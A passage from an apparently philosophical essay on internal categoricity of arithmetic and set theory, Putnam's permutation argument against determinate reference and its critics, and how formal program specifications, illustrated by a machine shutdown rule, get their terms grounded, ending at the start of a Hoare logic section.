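N(0) ∧ ∀x (N(x) → N(Sx)) ∧ ∀x (N(x) → Sx ≠ 0) ∧ ∀x∀y ((N(x) ∧ N(y) ∧ Sx = Sy) → x = y) ∧ ∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀x ((N(x) ∧ X(x)) → X(Sx))) → ∀x (N(x) → X(x)))

Here N, 0 and S are variables, so we can quantify over them. The theorem is then one sentence of second-order logic, in which ∃! means "there is exactly one":

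∀N₁∀0₁∀S₁∀N₂∀0₂∀S₂ ((PA(N₁, 0₁, S₁) ∧ PA(N₂, 0₂, S₂)) → ∃R (∀x∀y (R(x, y) → (N₁(x) ∧ N₂(y))) ∧ ∀x (N₁(x) → ∃!y R(x, y)) ∧ ∀y (N₂(y) → ∃!x R(x, y)) ∧ R(0₁, 0₂) ∧ ∀x∀y (R(x, y) → R(S₁x, S₂y))))

In words, if two systems both satisfy the axioms, some relation R pairs their members one to one and preserves zero and successor.

The proof is Dedekind's, except that comprehension now supplies the relation R and the sets to which the three inductions apply. The last induction, for example, uses the set of Michael's numbers that have a partner among Kurt's. Its definition uses Kurt's words, but comprehension gives a set for every formula of the shared language, and the induction axiom for Michael's numbers applies to every set. So all of Michael's numbers have partners. A computer could check each step, and no step depends on whether "every set" covers all subsets of the domain.

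Dedekind's theorem is about sentences and the models that make them true, and it holds only under full semantics. The internal theorem mentions neither sentences nor models. Väänänen (2020) explains how the two are related in *Tracing Internal Categoricity*. The internal theorem can be proved with the usual rules, so it is true in all full models and all Henkin models. Its truth in full models gives Dedekind's theorem. Its truth in Henkin models means that if a single Henkin model contains two systems that satisfy the axioms, it also contains a pairing between them. Separate Henkin models can still differ, since the numbers may all be standard in one and include the nonstandard number c in another.

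### Intolerance

Suppose Kurt affirms Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and Michael denies it. The internal theorem implies that they cannot both be right, even if each is talking about his own numbers. The same argument works for any arithmetical sentence φ, meaning one that uses only N, 0 and S and whose quantifiers range only over numbers and sets of numbers.

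1. Suppose that one system satisfies the axioms and makes φ true, while another satisfies them and makes φ false.
2. By the theorem, some relation pairs the two systems and preserves zero and successor. Everything in φ is built from these, so φ is true of both systems or false of both. This contradicts step 1.
3. So either every system that satisfies the axioms makes φ true, or every such system makes it false:

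∀N∀0∀S (PA(N, 0, S) → φ) ∨ ∀N∀0∀S (PA(N, 0, S) → ¬φ)

Button and Walsh call this property intolerance. Group theory doesn't have it, because the order in which one combines two elements affects the result in some groups but not in others. The corresponding disjunction is therefore false for the group axioms.

Whether a given program halts is also an arithmetical question, so Kurt and Michael can't both be right if one thinks it halts at some tick of his clock and the other thinks it halts at no tick of his own. However, intolerance doesn't settle which of them is wrong, because the rules prove the disjunction for every φ but prove neither disjunct for some φ.

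Button uses intolerance to explain how a person can have a precise concept of number even though the theory she learned it from leaves questions open. He suggests that a claim is indeterminate if we could make it right or wrong by sharpening its concepts in different ways. By intolerance, an arithmetical claim is either true on every way of sharpening "number" that satisfies the axioms or false on every such way, so it is determinate even if nobody can find out which. This requires that something satisfies the axioms. If nothing did, both alternatives would hold trivially, and every sentence would be determinately true and determinately false. Button simply asserts that there are numbers, as part of doing arithmetic.

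Maddy and Väänänen object to such arguments because some Henkin models may satisfy one half of the disjunction while others satisfy the other half. They make the point about set theory, but it applies equally to arithmetic. Button could reply that he never interprets the language from outside, so he has no reason to compare Henkin models. That reply is consistent, but his "determinate" then means only that rival answers contradict each other within the shared language.

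### What the theorem leaves open

Button and Walsh deny that an internal theorem can defeat a sceptic who appeals to deviant models or explain how mathematical words get their meaning. The theorem is about numbers, so to conclude anything about what the word "number" refers to, we would have to interpret the theorem's language, and then we would again have to choose between full and Henkin semantics. In *Philosophy and Model Theory* they state that no such result can show that a theory pins down a structure, even up to isomorphism.

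The shutdown rule illustrates this. Suppose Kurt and Michael write the specification together, each with his own words for ticks, and let both men's words stand for the same things in the Henkin model where the machine stops only at c. Both sets of axioms are true, each man's induction covers the other's vocabulary, and the required pairing exists because every tick can be paired with itself. Kurt and Michael agree on every arithmetical question, even though the machine runs for ever.

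On Button and Walsh's reading, Parsons answers the sceptic differently, by refusing to explain his words from outside his own language. In that language, "27" refers to 27, and there is nothing more to add. But this leaves open that every speaker might have private numbers. To address that worry, Kurt and Michael can use the theorem to establish that they are doing the same arithmetic. It doesn't show that they are talking about the same objects, since nothing settles whether 0₁ is identical to 0₂.

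Even this more modest result requires Kurt to take Michael's word that Michael's numbers satisfy the axioms, and to assume that Michael's "every set" means the same as his own. Button admits that he has no guarantee that two speakers share a logical language, and that if they don't, one could affirm a sentence and the other deny it without either being wrong. But he finds it hard to see how this could happen between people who accept the same rules of proof. That is a good answer to ordinary doubts about a colleague, but a sceptic will point out that the same rules of proof fit many Henkin models.

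### Doing it in first-order logic

Parsons himself wanted to avoid second-order logic. He thought that the idea of a number is more elementary than the idea of a set, and doubted that quantifiers over sets have a definite sense. (Maddy and Väänänen report that Shapiro, Field, and Button and Walsh all suspect his open-ended induction of being second-order quantification under another name.)

Väänänen proved a version of the theorem that needs only first-order PA. Let + and · be Kurt's operations and ⊕ and ⊗ Michael's, all on the same domain. Both pairs of operations obey PA, with induction for every formula built from the four symbols. Arithmetic can encode a finite list of pairs as a single number, so a formula can express that some number encodes a list which begins by pairing Kurt's zero with Michael's, goes up one step at a time on both sides, and ends by pairing u with v. Induction over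 Kurt's numbers shows that every u has exactly one such v, and induction over Michael's shows that every v has such a u. One can therefore prove in first-order logic that the formula defines an isomorphism.

This is consistent with the fact that PA has non-isomorphic models. Suppose that Kurt's operations are the ordinary ones on the ordinary numbers, while Michael's turn the same objects into a countable nonstandard model. Michael's operations satisfy induction for all formulas in his own vocabulary, and none of those formulas defines the numbers he can reach by counting. A formula in the joint vocabulary does define them, as exactly those with a partner among Kurt's numbers. Induction over Michael's numbers fails for that formula, so the example doesn't satisfy the combined axioms. Väänänen concludes that first-order arithmetic is categorical among the models it can "see", but not among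 models that someone constructs from outside.

The theorem depends on the shared domain. Maddy and Väänänen consider the case where Kurt's and Michael's numbers are separate objects, each system having only zero and successor. Induction for the joint vocabulary is then too weak, because no formula links particular numbers on one side with particular numbers on the other, and Michael's numbers can be nonstandard while Kurt's are standard. If both men work inside a third arithmetic that covers all the objects, the theorem holds again. But Kurt would then be reasoning from a broader point of view than his own, which Parsons wanted to avoid. Parsons suggested defining the pairing by recursion, starting with zero, but Maddy and Väänänen know of no first-order theorem that does what he needed.

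People who write a specification together don't have this difficulty, since they can stipulate the link. For each tick t of Kurt's clock, let f(t) be the tick that Michael's clock shows at the same moment. The specification can include the axioms f(0₁) = 0₂ and f(S₁t) = S₂f(t), and extend both men's induction to formulas containing f. We can then prove that f never takes the same value twice, by induction over Kurt's ticks, and that it reaches every tick of Michael's clock, by induction over Michael's.

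### What the theorems are good for

Maddy and Väänänen think categoricity theorems have served mathematical aims better than metaphysical ones, and they count Dedekind's project among the successes. Parsons, by contrast, wanted to know whether people's shared concept of number is definite, and a theorem may be the wrong way to answer that question.

They cite experiments by the psychologists Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, who showed university students a picture proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The picture starts with one dot, adds three more to make a two-by-two square, then five more to make a three-by-three square, and so on. The experimenters concentrated on students who understood the statement and were willing to extend it to nearby numbers, and asked them whether it might fail for some very large number. Only a third of those trained in mathematical proof,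 and fewer than a tenth of the others, firmly ruled this out. Nearly 40 per cent of the untrained students thought a counterexample was plausible, and one remarked that it is too hard to draw a million dots.

If other experiments confirm this, the everyday concept of number may not include full induction. A theorem that assumes induction for both speakers couldn't then show that ordinary people share one concept of number. People who sign a specification containing the induction axioms avoid this difficulty because they have explicitly accepted induction, whatever they thought before.

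Maddy and Väänänen do find the first-order theorems useful for showing that categoricity comes from a link between two vocabularies. This link is easy to overlook in the second-order proof because comprehension provides it automatically, whereas the first-order versions have to state it.

### Sets and the generic multiverse

Väänänen also proved a first-order theorem for set theory. Suppose two people use different membership relations on the same domain, each relation satisfies ZFC, and each person's axiom schemas cover formulas that contain both relations. Then some formula defines an isomorphism between the two systems, so the two people can't both be right if they disagree about the continuum hypothesis. Universes built by Cohen's method aren't counterexamples, because the proof that such a universe satisfies ZFC covers only formulas in its own vocabulary.

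Button and Walsh think that results like this make it harder to defend the view that the continuum hypothesis is indeterminate. Maddy and Väänänen disagree. They argue that someone who really understands mathematics through proof will ask whether set theorists will ever find an axiom that settles the hypothesis and is fruitful enough to adopt, rather than whether the hypothesis has a truth value. Internal categoricity gives no assurance that set theorists will find such an axiom.

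Meadows (2025), in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse*, raises a further problem by applying the same test to a theory for people who accept that the continuum hypothesis has no single answer. The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin had described a "generic multiverse" containing every universe reachable from a given one by finitely many steps of Cohen's method, forwards or backwards. John Steel turned this picture into an axiomatic theory, MV, with variables for worlds as well as sets. In MV, the continuum hypothesis can be stated only relative to a world, and it is true in some worlds and false in others.

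Meadows proved that MV is not internally categorical with Steel's axioms, but is with another list of axioms that has the same consequences. This is possible because two lists can have the same consequences in the original vocabulary but different ones once someone adds new symbols, since a schema then gains new instances and a single sentence does not. The same is true of PA and ZFC, which also have axiomatisations that are not internally categorical. So whether two parties can prove that they mean the same thing may depend on how they wrote down their axioms, even if they could derive all the same things before the new symbols were added.

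Two users of MV who adopt the second list can prove that their multiverses are isomorphic. If internal categoricity showed ZFC's users that the continuum hypothesis is determinate, a parallel argument would show MV's users that it is indeterminate. The two conclusions can't both be correct, so Meadows infers that the argument from internal categoricity to a fixed subject matter probably fails, or at least needs much more work. He thinks the theorem may still help MV's users show that their position is coherent.

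This is less of a problem in arithmetic, because all the worlds of a generic multiverse share the same natural numbers, and so the same programs halt in each. The *Corrigendum & Addendum to "Categoricity-like Properties in the First Order Realm"* (2026) also reports a result by Gruza and Łełyk that the means sufficient to prove categoricity for second-order arithmetic, third-order arithmetic and so on are not sufficient for ZF, even if one only asks for categoricity up to a given height.

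### The pluralists

The Polish logician Andrzej Mostowski argued in 1967 that Cohen's discoveries had shown set theory to be like group theory. Set theorists, unlike group theorists, did not intend their axioms to have many different models, he wrote, "but the results are just the same". He also regarded second-order logic as part of set theory. A pluralist who agrees with him can accept every categoricity theorem and conclude that if there are many universes of sets, there are also many ranges for second-order quantifiers.

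Hamkins defends the same view today, arguing that set theorists seem to have discovered many universes of sets. He is willing to extend it to arithmetic. *Mathematical determinacy and internal categoricity* notes that he suggests different universes of sets may contain different natural-number structures. Mostowski himself pointed out a drawback of pluralism. If there are many set theories, none of them can be the foundation of mathematics, and what they have in common may be too weak for that purpose.

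Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, explains why the internal theorem doesn't force a pluralist about arithmetic to abandon pluralism either. If PA is consistent, one can add either Con(PA), the arithmetical sentence that PA is consistent, or its negation to PA without contradiction. One kind of pluralist holds that the two extended theories are equally justified within a single language. Intolerance implies that they can't both be right, but not that anyone has a better reason to accept one than the other.

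In 2025, Picollo and Waxman defended another kind of pluralism, in which each theory can be true in its own language, and a language includes how its speakers reason as well as its symbols. Cheng argues that using the internal theorem against this view requires assuming that the two languages can merge into one, that each side's induction covers the merged vocabulary, and that a background arithmetic governs both. A pluralist can consistently reject all three assumptions, so only people who already accept a common framework will find the theorem persuasive. Cheng is not a pluralist, but thinks the case against pluralism has to rest on reasons for preferring some axioms to others. Those reasons are harder to find for certain arithmetical sentences that Harvey Friedman discovered, whose proofs require axioms about very large infinite sets.

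Cheng is right that the theorem can't force anyone to merge languages, but refusing is harder in arithmetic than in set theory. A community that accepts the negation of Con(PA) believes that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If PA is consistent, nobody who counts through the steps of that proof will ever reach the end. If members of the community learn another community's word for "number" and apply their own induction to it, they can prove that the two number systems match, and the disagreement about Con(PA) becomes an ordinary contradiction. To prevent this, the pluralist must say that the community's induction doesn't cover a predicate its members fully understand. That is a coherent way to use "number", but few people who reason by induction would recognise it as their own.

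### Two parties to one specification

A buyer and a supplier who sign the same specification have already accepted the common framework that the pluralist rejects. If they write induction as a schema that covers both vocabularies, and link their clocks with a function such as f, they can give a finite, computer-checkable proof that their clocks have the same structure. Neither can then end a dispute about whether a program halts by saying that it halts on one clock but not on the other. They don't need to agree on a semantics for second-order logic, or even discuss one, to have this assurance.

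The proof covers the buyer's and supplier's clocks but not the machine. "Off" is not an arithmetical word, so intolerance doesn't apply to sentences that contain it. The buyer's "off" may be true of machine A and the supplier's of machine B, in which case the shutdown rule can be false in the buyer's words and true in the supplier's without contradiction. They could add an axiom that the buyer's "off" applies at t exactly when the supplier's applies at f(t). Their verdicts would then have to agree, but the axiom would be equally true if both were talking about machine B.

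## The view that facts about use and causation fix reference, not added sentences

Categoricity can't distinguish between isomorphic structures, so it leaves open whether the buyer and the supplier are talking about machine A or machine B. Putnam's permutation argument needs only one machine, because it builds an isomorphic copy out of the original objects.

### Swapping a cat and a cherry

This example uses a domain of four objects: a cat called Nana, a cherry, a mat, and u, an utterance of the word "cat". Nana is on the mat, and the sight of her caused u. The middle column below gives the intended interpretation of six expressions, and the last column swaps Nana and the cherry throughout that interpretation.

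| Expression | Intended interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | Nana | the cherry |
| "cherry" | the cherry | Nana |
| "mat" | the mat | the mat |
| "is on" | (Nana, the mat) | (the cherry, the mat) |
| "causes" | (Nana, u) | (the cherry, u) |
| "refers to" | (u, Nana) | (u, the cherry) |

"A cat is on a mat" is true in the intended interpretation because Nana is a cat and is on the mat. It is also true after the swap, because "cat" now applies to the cherry and "is on" now relates the cherry to the mat. "No cherry is on a mat" is true in both interpretations too. After the swap, "cherry" applies only to Nana, and "is on" no longer relates her to the mat.

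Every other sentence built from these words also keeps its truth value. Let π be the swap, so that π(Nana) is the cherry, π(the cherry) is Nana, and π maps the mat and u to themselves.

1. An object a falls under a word in the intended interpretation exactly when π(a) falls under it after the swap, and the same goes for pairs. We built the last column that way.
2. The truth value of a compound formed with "not", "and" or "if … then" depends only on the truth values of its parts, so the agreement carries over to compounds.
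3. If some object a makes φ(x) true in the intended interpretation, then π(a) makes it true after the swap. Every object is π of something, so the converse holds as well. "There is an x such that φ(x)" therefore has the same truth value both times, and so does "for all x, φ(x)".

The argument works for any permutation of any domain. It is the push-through construction again, with the domain's own members as the new objects. If the world contains exactly as many cats as cherries, a permutation can make "cat" refer to all the cherries.

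The last two rows of the table matter most for Putnam's argument. Adding the sentence "u refers to whatever causes u" would not exclude the swap, because that sentence is true both in the intended interpretation and after the swap.

*Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser 1995) describes an example Putnam gave in 1981 that changes what "cat" and "mat" refer to but keeps the usual meaning of "is on". This avoids the complaint that "is on" no longer means anything like *on*, since the cherry isn't really on the mat. In any possible world that contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" stands for cherries and "mat" for trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual referents. In the remaining worlds, where no cat is on a mat, Putnam chose referents that make the sentence "A cat is on a mat" false. The sentence then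 has the right truth value in every possible world, even though "cat" stands for cherries in the actual one. So fixing the truth conditions of a sentence doesn't fix the reference of its words.

### The constraint and the statement of it

Nana, a cat, caused the utterance, and the cherry didn't. Reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change that fact about the cat and the noise.

Lewis bases his answer to Putnam on this view. Let C be some constraint on interpretations, for example that a word must stand for whatever causes people to use it, and let C-theory be the sentences that state C. The constraint requires an interpretation to conform to C, but Putnam treats it as requiring that C-theory come out true. The interpretation in the last column of the table makes C-theory true but doesn't conform to C, because it makes "cat" stand for a cherry that had no part in causing u.

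Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, gives the same answer and says that causal relations fix the referent of the word "causes" too, as they do for any other word. He notes that Putnam himself had correctly described the realist as claiming that reference is "fixed by causation itself".

Speakers don't need to know about the constraint. In the theories described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *historical causal theories*, causal chains determine what a name refers to, and an ordinary speaker usually can't trace them. Putnam and Saul Kripke devised the original versions of these theories. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam explained that they were never meant to solve the present problem. They presuppose that people can single out an individual at a naming ceremony, and describe how the name then passes from speaker to speaker.

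Putnam replied that the newer causal theorists hope the world will fix a referent for each word even if speakers can't. "We interpret our languages or nothing does," he wrote. There is some truth in this, since English speakers could have used the sound "cat" for gnats. Lewis thinks the slogan also explains why Putnam found the just-more-theory objection so convincing. If people make a theory of reference true by deciding on it, then every constraint is a stipulation, something they say or think, and Putnam can reinterpret it with everything else they say or think. Lewis concludes that people don't make the theory true. They choose their words, but their choices don't determine what the words refer to, or even which facts determine it.

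Lewis also finds Putnam inconsistent. Putnam allowed that Platonists escape his argument if they credit the mind with a special power of grasping objects. But the word "grasps" is as open to reinterpretation as "causes". If a mental power could fix reference without being described in a theory, it is hard to see why a causal link couldn't.

### Who has to prove what

Lewis thinks the debate can look like a stalemate partly because of the rules of philosophical argument. A challenger asks how determinate reference is possible, and a respondent describes some constraint on reference. The challenger then asks how the words of that description got their reference. If the respondent repeats his answer, he begs the question, and if he gives a new one, he faces the same challenge. He can't win, even though his first answer may have been correct and the constraint it described may have given its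 own words determinate reference.

Berry proposes better rules in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*. In Berry's imagined game, a perverse interpreter tries to give a third person's words an unintended meaning, and a realist wins if she has a principled reason to reject each attempt. The realist may use all her own views about physics, sets and reference, because the sceptic claims to have found a conflict among exactly those views. But she may not assume that the third person's words already have their intended meaning.

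Under these rules, "Nana caused that utterance" is a legitimate move. To answer it, the sceptic would have to show that it conflicts with something else the realist believes. Pointing out that "caused" has other interpretations doesn't show that. So for words like "cat", the burden of proof is on Putnam. Devitt complains that Putnam never tried to meet it and only repeated the original objection.

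### Which causal relation is reference?

The realist still has to explain what the relevant causal relation is, and Devitt came to think that his own earlier reply had been too quick. Uses of "cat" have some causal connection with dogs as well as cats, so one could define a contrived relation, reference*, as whatever causal connection links "cat" with dogs. Reference and reference* are different relations, but a causal theorist should also be able to say what is special about reference.

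Devitt answers that reference explains what people do. A woman sees a cat named Nana, thinks that she loves that cat, and strokes her. If her thought is about cats, it helps explain the stroking, and Nana's presence helps explain the thought. An interpretation on which she was thinking about dogs explains neither. Similarly, when someone acts on a true belief of the form "if I do x, I will get y", she gets what "y" refers to, but she may well not get what "y" refers* to, where reference* is the relation a rival interpretation substitutes for reference.

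The connection between belief and action separates machine A from machine B, which no sentence in the specification could do. Someone believes that pressing a certain button will stop the machine, so she walks over to A and presses it. If her belief is true, A stops. If we interpret her as thinking about B, we can't explain why she walked to A.

Putnam tried to block causal theories with his 1981 example of cats and cherries. Since "a cat is on a mat" and its reinterpretation have the same truth value in every possible world, he argued, they describe the same event, so anything causally connected to what one describes is also connected to what the other describes. Devitt finds this hard to accept, and adds that even if it were right, it would apply only to the event of some cat's being on some mat. It wouldn't show that cats, which are what a causal theory of "cat" is about, have the same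 causal relations as cherries.

Devitt acknowledges two other difficulties. One is Putnam's argument that the distinction between causes and background conditions reflects human interests and isn't part of the physical world. When a match lights, for example, people call the striking the cause and treat the oxygen as a background condition. Devitt still thinks nature provides some basis for distinguishing the relation of "cat" to cats from its relation to dogs, but admits he has nothing interesting to say in support. He does point out that if Putnam is right, the same problem affects everything that psychology, economics and history explain causally. The other difficulty is the "qua-problem". Whenever Nana causes someone to say "cat", so do a feline, a mammal, and a temporal part of Nana. Something has to determine which of these the word refers to, and Devitt doubts that causal history alone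 can do so.

These gaps are serious, but they are much smaller than the one Putnam described, because a theory of reference can rule out that "cat" refers to cherries even if it can't yet settle whether the word refers to cats or felines.

### Natural classes

Lewis thinks that descriptions, many of them about causes, mostly fix reference, so he doesn't rely on a causal theory. For example, "beech" might stand for the kind of tree that causes a person's uses of "beech" in a certain way. He acknowledges that these descriptions are just more theory, so he needs something else to fix what their words refer to.

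Lewis finds the constraint on reference in the things that words stand for, adapting an idea of the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most classes are arbitrary, but a few correspond to real similarities and differences in nature, and these natural classes are more eligible to be referents. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The class of "grue" things (green if examined before some date, otherwise blue) is less natural still, but far more natural than most classes. The basic properties of physics, such as mass and charge, are the most eligible, and other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to the basic ones. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances using eligible referents against making people's total theory true. It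 needn't be perfect on either count, so a word can have an odd referent if there is good reason for it, and a theory can turn out false.

The four-object example shows why eligibility has to be judged for an interpretation as a whole. Cherries are about as natural a class as cats, so "cat" alone gives no reason to prefer the intended interpretation. In a world with many objects, however, the swap turns "is on" and "causes" into relations that can be described only by listing exceptions for cats and cherries. The swapped interpretation is therefore less eligible overall.

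Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are fundamental, so someone who takes physics at face value already accepts that some classifications are better than others. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why words should tend to refer to natural classes. Button and Walsh note that Putnam always asked his opponents why their preferred interpretations were better accounts of reference. Devitt can answer that the right interpretation explains actions. Lewis argues mainly by elimination that Putnam's conclusion is incredible, so something must make it false, and naturalness could do that.

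Naturalness also fails to distinguish the two machines, since B's ticks are as natural as A's and being off is the same property in both. But it can keep the word "causes" referring to causation. A sentence such as "the machine in question is the one that causes this reading" would then help select A, provided that "this reading" already refers to the right reading.

Van Fraassen objects that Lewis needs natural classes only because he asks how language as a whole got its reference. He argues that if someone could explain how each stage of a language grew out of the stage before, back to our earliest speaking ancestors, there would be no further question about how the whole language got its reference. How words acquire a stable use is a matter for empirical science.

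### What speakers can say about their own words

Van Fraassen's own answer to Putnam uses a language whose only non-logical word is "water". One theory in this language contains, for every number N, the sentence "At least N things are water and at least N things are not". The theory is consistent, so by Putnam's argument it is true in any infinite world. But if there are only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a collection of them, then there are only finitely many samples and the theory is false. It is true under some interpretations, but in all of them "water" stands for something other than water.

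A theory in our own language can be false even though some interpretation makes it true. Anthropologists who study recordings of an unknown language can only say that a sentence is true if its words mean certain things, but people aren't in that position with words they use themselves. Van Fraassen puts this as a dilemma. If we can't describe the things in the world, we can't specify any deviant assignment of words to them. If we can describe them, we can also say which assignments are wrong, namely those on which "cat" doesn't stand for cats.

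He calls "'cat' denotes cats" a pragmatic tautology: nobody who uses the word can coherently deny it, though it isn't a necessary truth, since English could have developed differently. A Dutch speaker learning English can ask in Dutch whether "cat" is a word for *katten*, and has to investigate to find out. In English, the same question is whether "cat" is a word for cats, and an English speaker can only answer yes.

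This explains why the sceptic's worry disappears when people try to apply it to their own words, but not why those words have the referents they do. According to the abstract on PhilPapers, Mathias Frisch argued in 1999 that van Fraassen's reply fails as it stands but suggests what a successful one might look like.

The reply also has limited use for formal specifications, because someone other than the writer usually has to read them. The writer of the shutdown rule can say, truly and trivially, that "Off" applies when the machine is off. An engineer in another building who receives the file is in the Dutch learner's position. She has to find out which machine the writer meant by asking or going to look.

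### Numbers and physical time

Numbers cause nothing, so causal links can't single them out. It is also not obvious how a ranking that starts from mass and charge could place the standard numbers above a nonstandard model of PA. Berry observes that many philosophers therefore take Putnam's argument seriously for numbers while assuming that it has some answer for rabbits and electrons.

Hartry Field tried to use the second kind of reference to secure the first. Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, states the proposal in two parts:

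- **An assumption about time.** Consider series of events that have a first and a last member, with at least one second between any two members. There are arbitrarily long finite series of this kind, but no infinite ones.
- **An account of "finitely many".** There are finitely many φ's exactly when one can match them, one to one, with members of some set of events that has an earliest and a latest member and in which any two events are at least one second apart.

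By ruling out infinite series, the assumption implies that time is Archimedean, meaning that someone who keeps adding seconds will eventually pass any given moment. Whether time is like this is a question for physics. If it is, and if words such as "event", "earlier" and "second" have their ordinary reference, then "finitely many" can't have a deviant meaning. Suppose an interpretation counted the numbers below a nonstandard number c as finitely many. By Field's account, it would match them with events between some first and last event, all at least a second apart. There are infinitely many such numbers, so there would be infinitely many such events, which the assumption rules out.

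In the shutdown example we can use time more directly. Let e(t) be the physical event of the clock's reaching tick t. We add an axiom that e(t + 1) happens at least one second after e(t), and extend induction to formulas that contain e. By induction, e(t) is then at least one second later than e(s) whenever s comes before t. If the machine stopped only at c, e(c) would come after e(1), e(2), e(3) and so on, and hence more than n seconds after the button press for every ordinary number n. No event can come that late if time is Archimedean. So a machine that follows the rule stops after finitely many seconds, and the specification needs neither second-order quantifiers nor a special word for "finite".

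This way of fixing reference requires time to be endless, because a clock that satisfies Peano arithmetic (PA) has no last tick. If the universe ends, there will be too few events to match the ticks, and the writer of the specification would have to describe a clock that also ends.

Franzén objects that none of this would persuade anyone who thought "finitely many" indeterminate, because Field's assumption itself contains the words "finite" and "infinite". However those words are understood, the conclusion would hold in the same sense. Field agreed in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* (1998). He was writing for people who, like almost everybody, are inclined to think that "finite" is determinate, but who can't see how it could be if usage alone fixes its meaning and usage has nonstandard models. Putnam's moderate realist holds a position close to this, and for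 her the proposal is an advance, since it identifies a natural fact that could fix the meaning of "finite".

This view makes the determinacy of arithmetic depend on cosmology. In another posting to the same mailing list, *Simpson query*, Field acknowledged that his explanation relies on empirical assumptions that could be wrong. If they are, he thinks people must accept that "finite" is radically indeterminate. He later explained that a generalisation could then hold for every genuine natural number without being determinately true. For example, a machine could be on at every tick that anyone might count to, and "it never stops" would still not be determinately true.

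It is hard to believe that a discovery about the remote future could make it indeterminate whether a given program halts. Field's proposal is more plausible as one way a word *could* get a definite meaning than as the reason "finite" has one.

Berry defends the more modest kind of claim. She argues that if people can refer definitely to certain physical notions, including physical possibility, then under a mild physical assumption nobody can interpret their number words in a nonstandard way. She concludes that it is unstable to accept Putnam's argument for numbers and reject it for physics, but she doesn't claim to explain how people came to understand numbers. Appealing to physical possibility also makes the argument depend less on what actually happens. Putnam would still ask what fixes the reference of "possible", as he did with "would have", and Berry grants that her argument needs an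 answer to that.

Berry is less impressed by Vann McGee's appeal to how people use induction. McGee suggests that people are committed to induction for any predicate they could ever add to their language, even one that only a god could introduce, by pointing at the standard part of a nonstandard model. Berry replies that a definite grasp of "any predicate that could be added" is suspiciously like a definite grasp of "any subset".

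### Grounding axioms and grounding

The sentences we added about e, events and seconds form a grounding axiom, the part of a specification that says what its terms refer to, for example through causes or sensors. Adding these sentences does not stop a determined misreader, because the compactness theorem applies to the enlarged specification as it did to the old one, and gives a model in which the machine stops only at c. In that model, "event" covers something that comes more than n "seconds" after the button press for every ordinary n. The fact that "event" and "second" refer to real events and real seconds, together with the structure of time, excludes c.

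Grounding is a relation between a symbol and a thing, and whether it holds doesn't depend on what sentences anyone has written. Suppose a monitoring program decides whether "Off" applies by reading a memory cell that engineers intend to wire to machine A. If they wire it to machine B by mistake, the program will monitor B, even if its specification contains the sentence "Off applies exactly when machine A is off". If they wire it to A, the program will monitor A with or without that sentence.

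Putnam recognized only part of this when he discussed computers in *Models and Reality*. Cognitive psychologists of the time compared the brain to a computer with an internal language, "mentalese", in which it represents the outside world. Putnam argued that if the brain understands mentalese by having a program for using it, it is unclear how a word of mentalese could stand for a set of external things, because a program "refers only to what is inside the computer".

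Putnam's "just more theory" objection holds for the text of a program. An instruction such as "if cell 7 contains 0, report that the machine is off" mentions a cell, and adding more code will not determine what that cell is wired to. But a program running in a machine with sensors also has causal connections with its surroundings, which are not part of the code. Putnam expected psychologists to describe the devices that carry information from the environment into the nervous system, and he thought causal theorists might be looking for such a description. He answered that the description would be more theory. A causal theorist will agree, but will hold that the devices themselves fix reference, whether or not anyone describes them.

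Even with a wire, a practical form of the qua-problem remains. The cell's content depends on whether A is off, but also on the sensor and on the current in the wire. If the sensor breaks and the cell shows 0 while A is running, we want to say that the program's report about A is false. Someone could reply that "Off" only ever stood for the sensor's reading, which would make the report true. Devitt's appeal to action helps here, because people installed the wire to track A, and when the alarm sounds they run to A, not to the sensor. But then the grounding of "Off" consists partly in what people do with the program's reports, which a wiring diagram would not show.

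Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, turn a similar distinction into a test for AI systems. Their audit separates the system's own mechanisms from the auditor's interpretation. If the auditor supplies the rule for reading meanings off the system's internal states, that rule is credited to the measuring instrument and not to the system. The auditor tests whether a mechanism matters by switching it off and checking whether the system does worse at its task. In a toy grid world, their agent interpreted all six of its basic words accurately but failed on a held-out combination. It failed even though combining its own interpretations of the single words by the stated rule would have given the right result.

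The auditor has to declare in advance what each word should mean, and that declaration is itself a set of sentences. Quigley and Maynard concede that a system's agreement with the declaration may show only that the system fits an analyst's assignment, which may not capture the system's own content. In practice this matters little for a word like "off", because the auditor can inspect the machine, but it matters more for words like "harm", where it isn't clear what the auditor would inspect.

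Grounding axioms are still worth writing, because a person who already uses the words "machine A" can read the axiom, find the machine and attach the wire to it. The axiom then brings about the grounding through someone who understands it.

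## Program specifications that are met only in an unintended model

A wire can determine which machine a program's reports are about, but not what counts as a run of the program. In the 1970s, logicians in Budapest showed that the usual method of proving programs correct doesn't determine this either. The method doesn't rule out runs that stop at a step no one could reach by counting from the start.

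### Hoare logic

Tony Hoare published Hoare logic in 1969, building on earlier work by Robert Floyd. Its statements are triples of the form {P} S {Q}, where S is a program and P and Q are conditions on the program's variables. The triple means that if S starts in a state satisfying P and eventually stops, its final state satisfies Q. Computer scientists call this partial correctness, because a program that never stops satisfies every triple.

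The following program copies the number z into y, using x to count down:

y := 0; x := z; while x ≠ 0 do (x := x − 1; y := y + 1)

We want to prove that y = z when it stops. Hoare's rule for an assignment x := E is that whatever should be true of x afterwards must be true of E beforehand, and triples for successive commands can be chained together. The rule for loops needs an invariant, a condition I that each pass through the loop preserves:

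If {I ∧ B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}.

For the copying program, I is x + y = z.

1. After the first two assignments x is z and y is 0, so the invariant is true.
2. Each pass takes 1 from x and adds 1 to y, so the sum stays the same.
3. If the loop stops, the invariant is still true and x is 0. Hence y = z.

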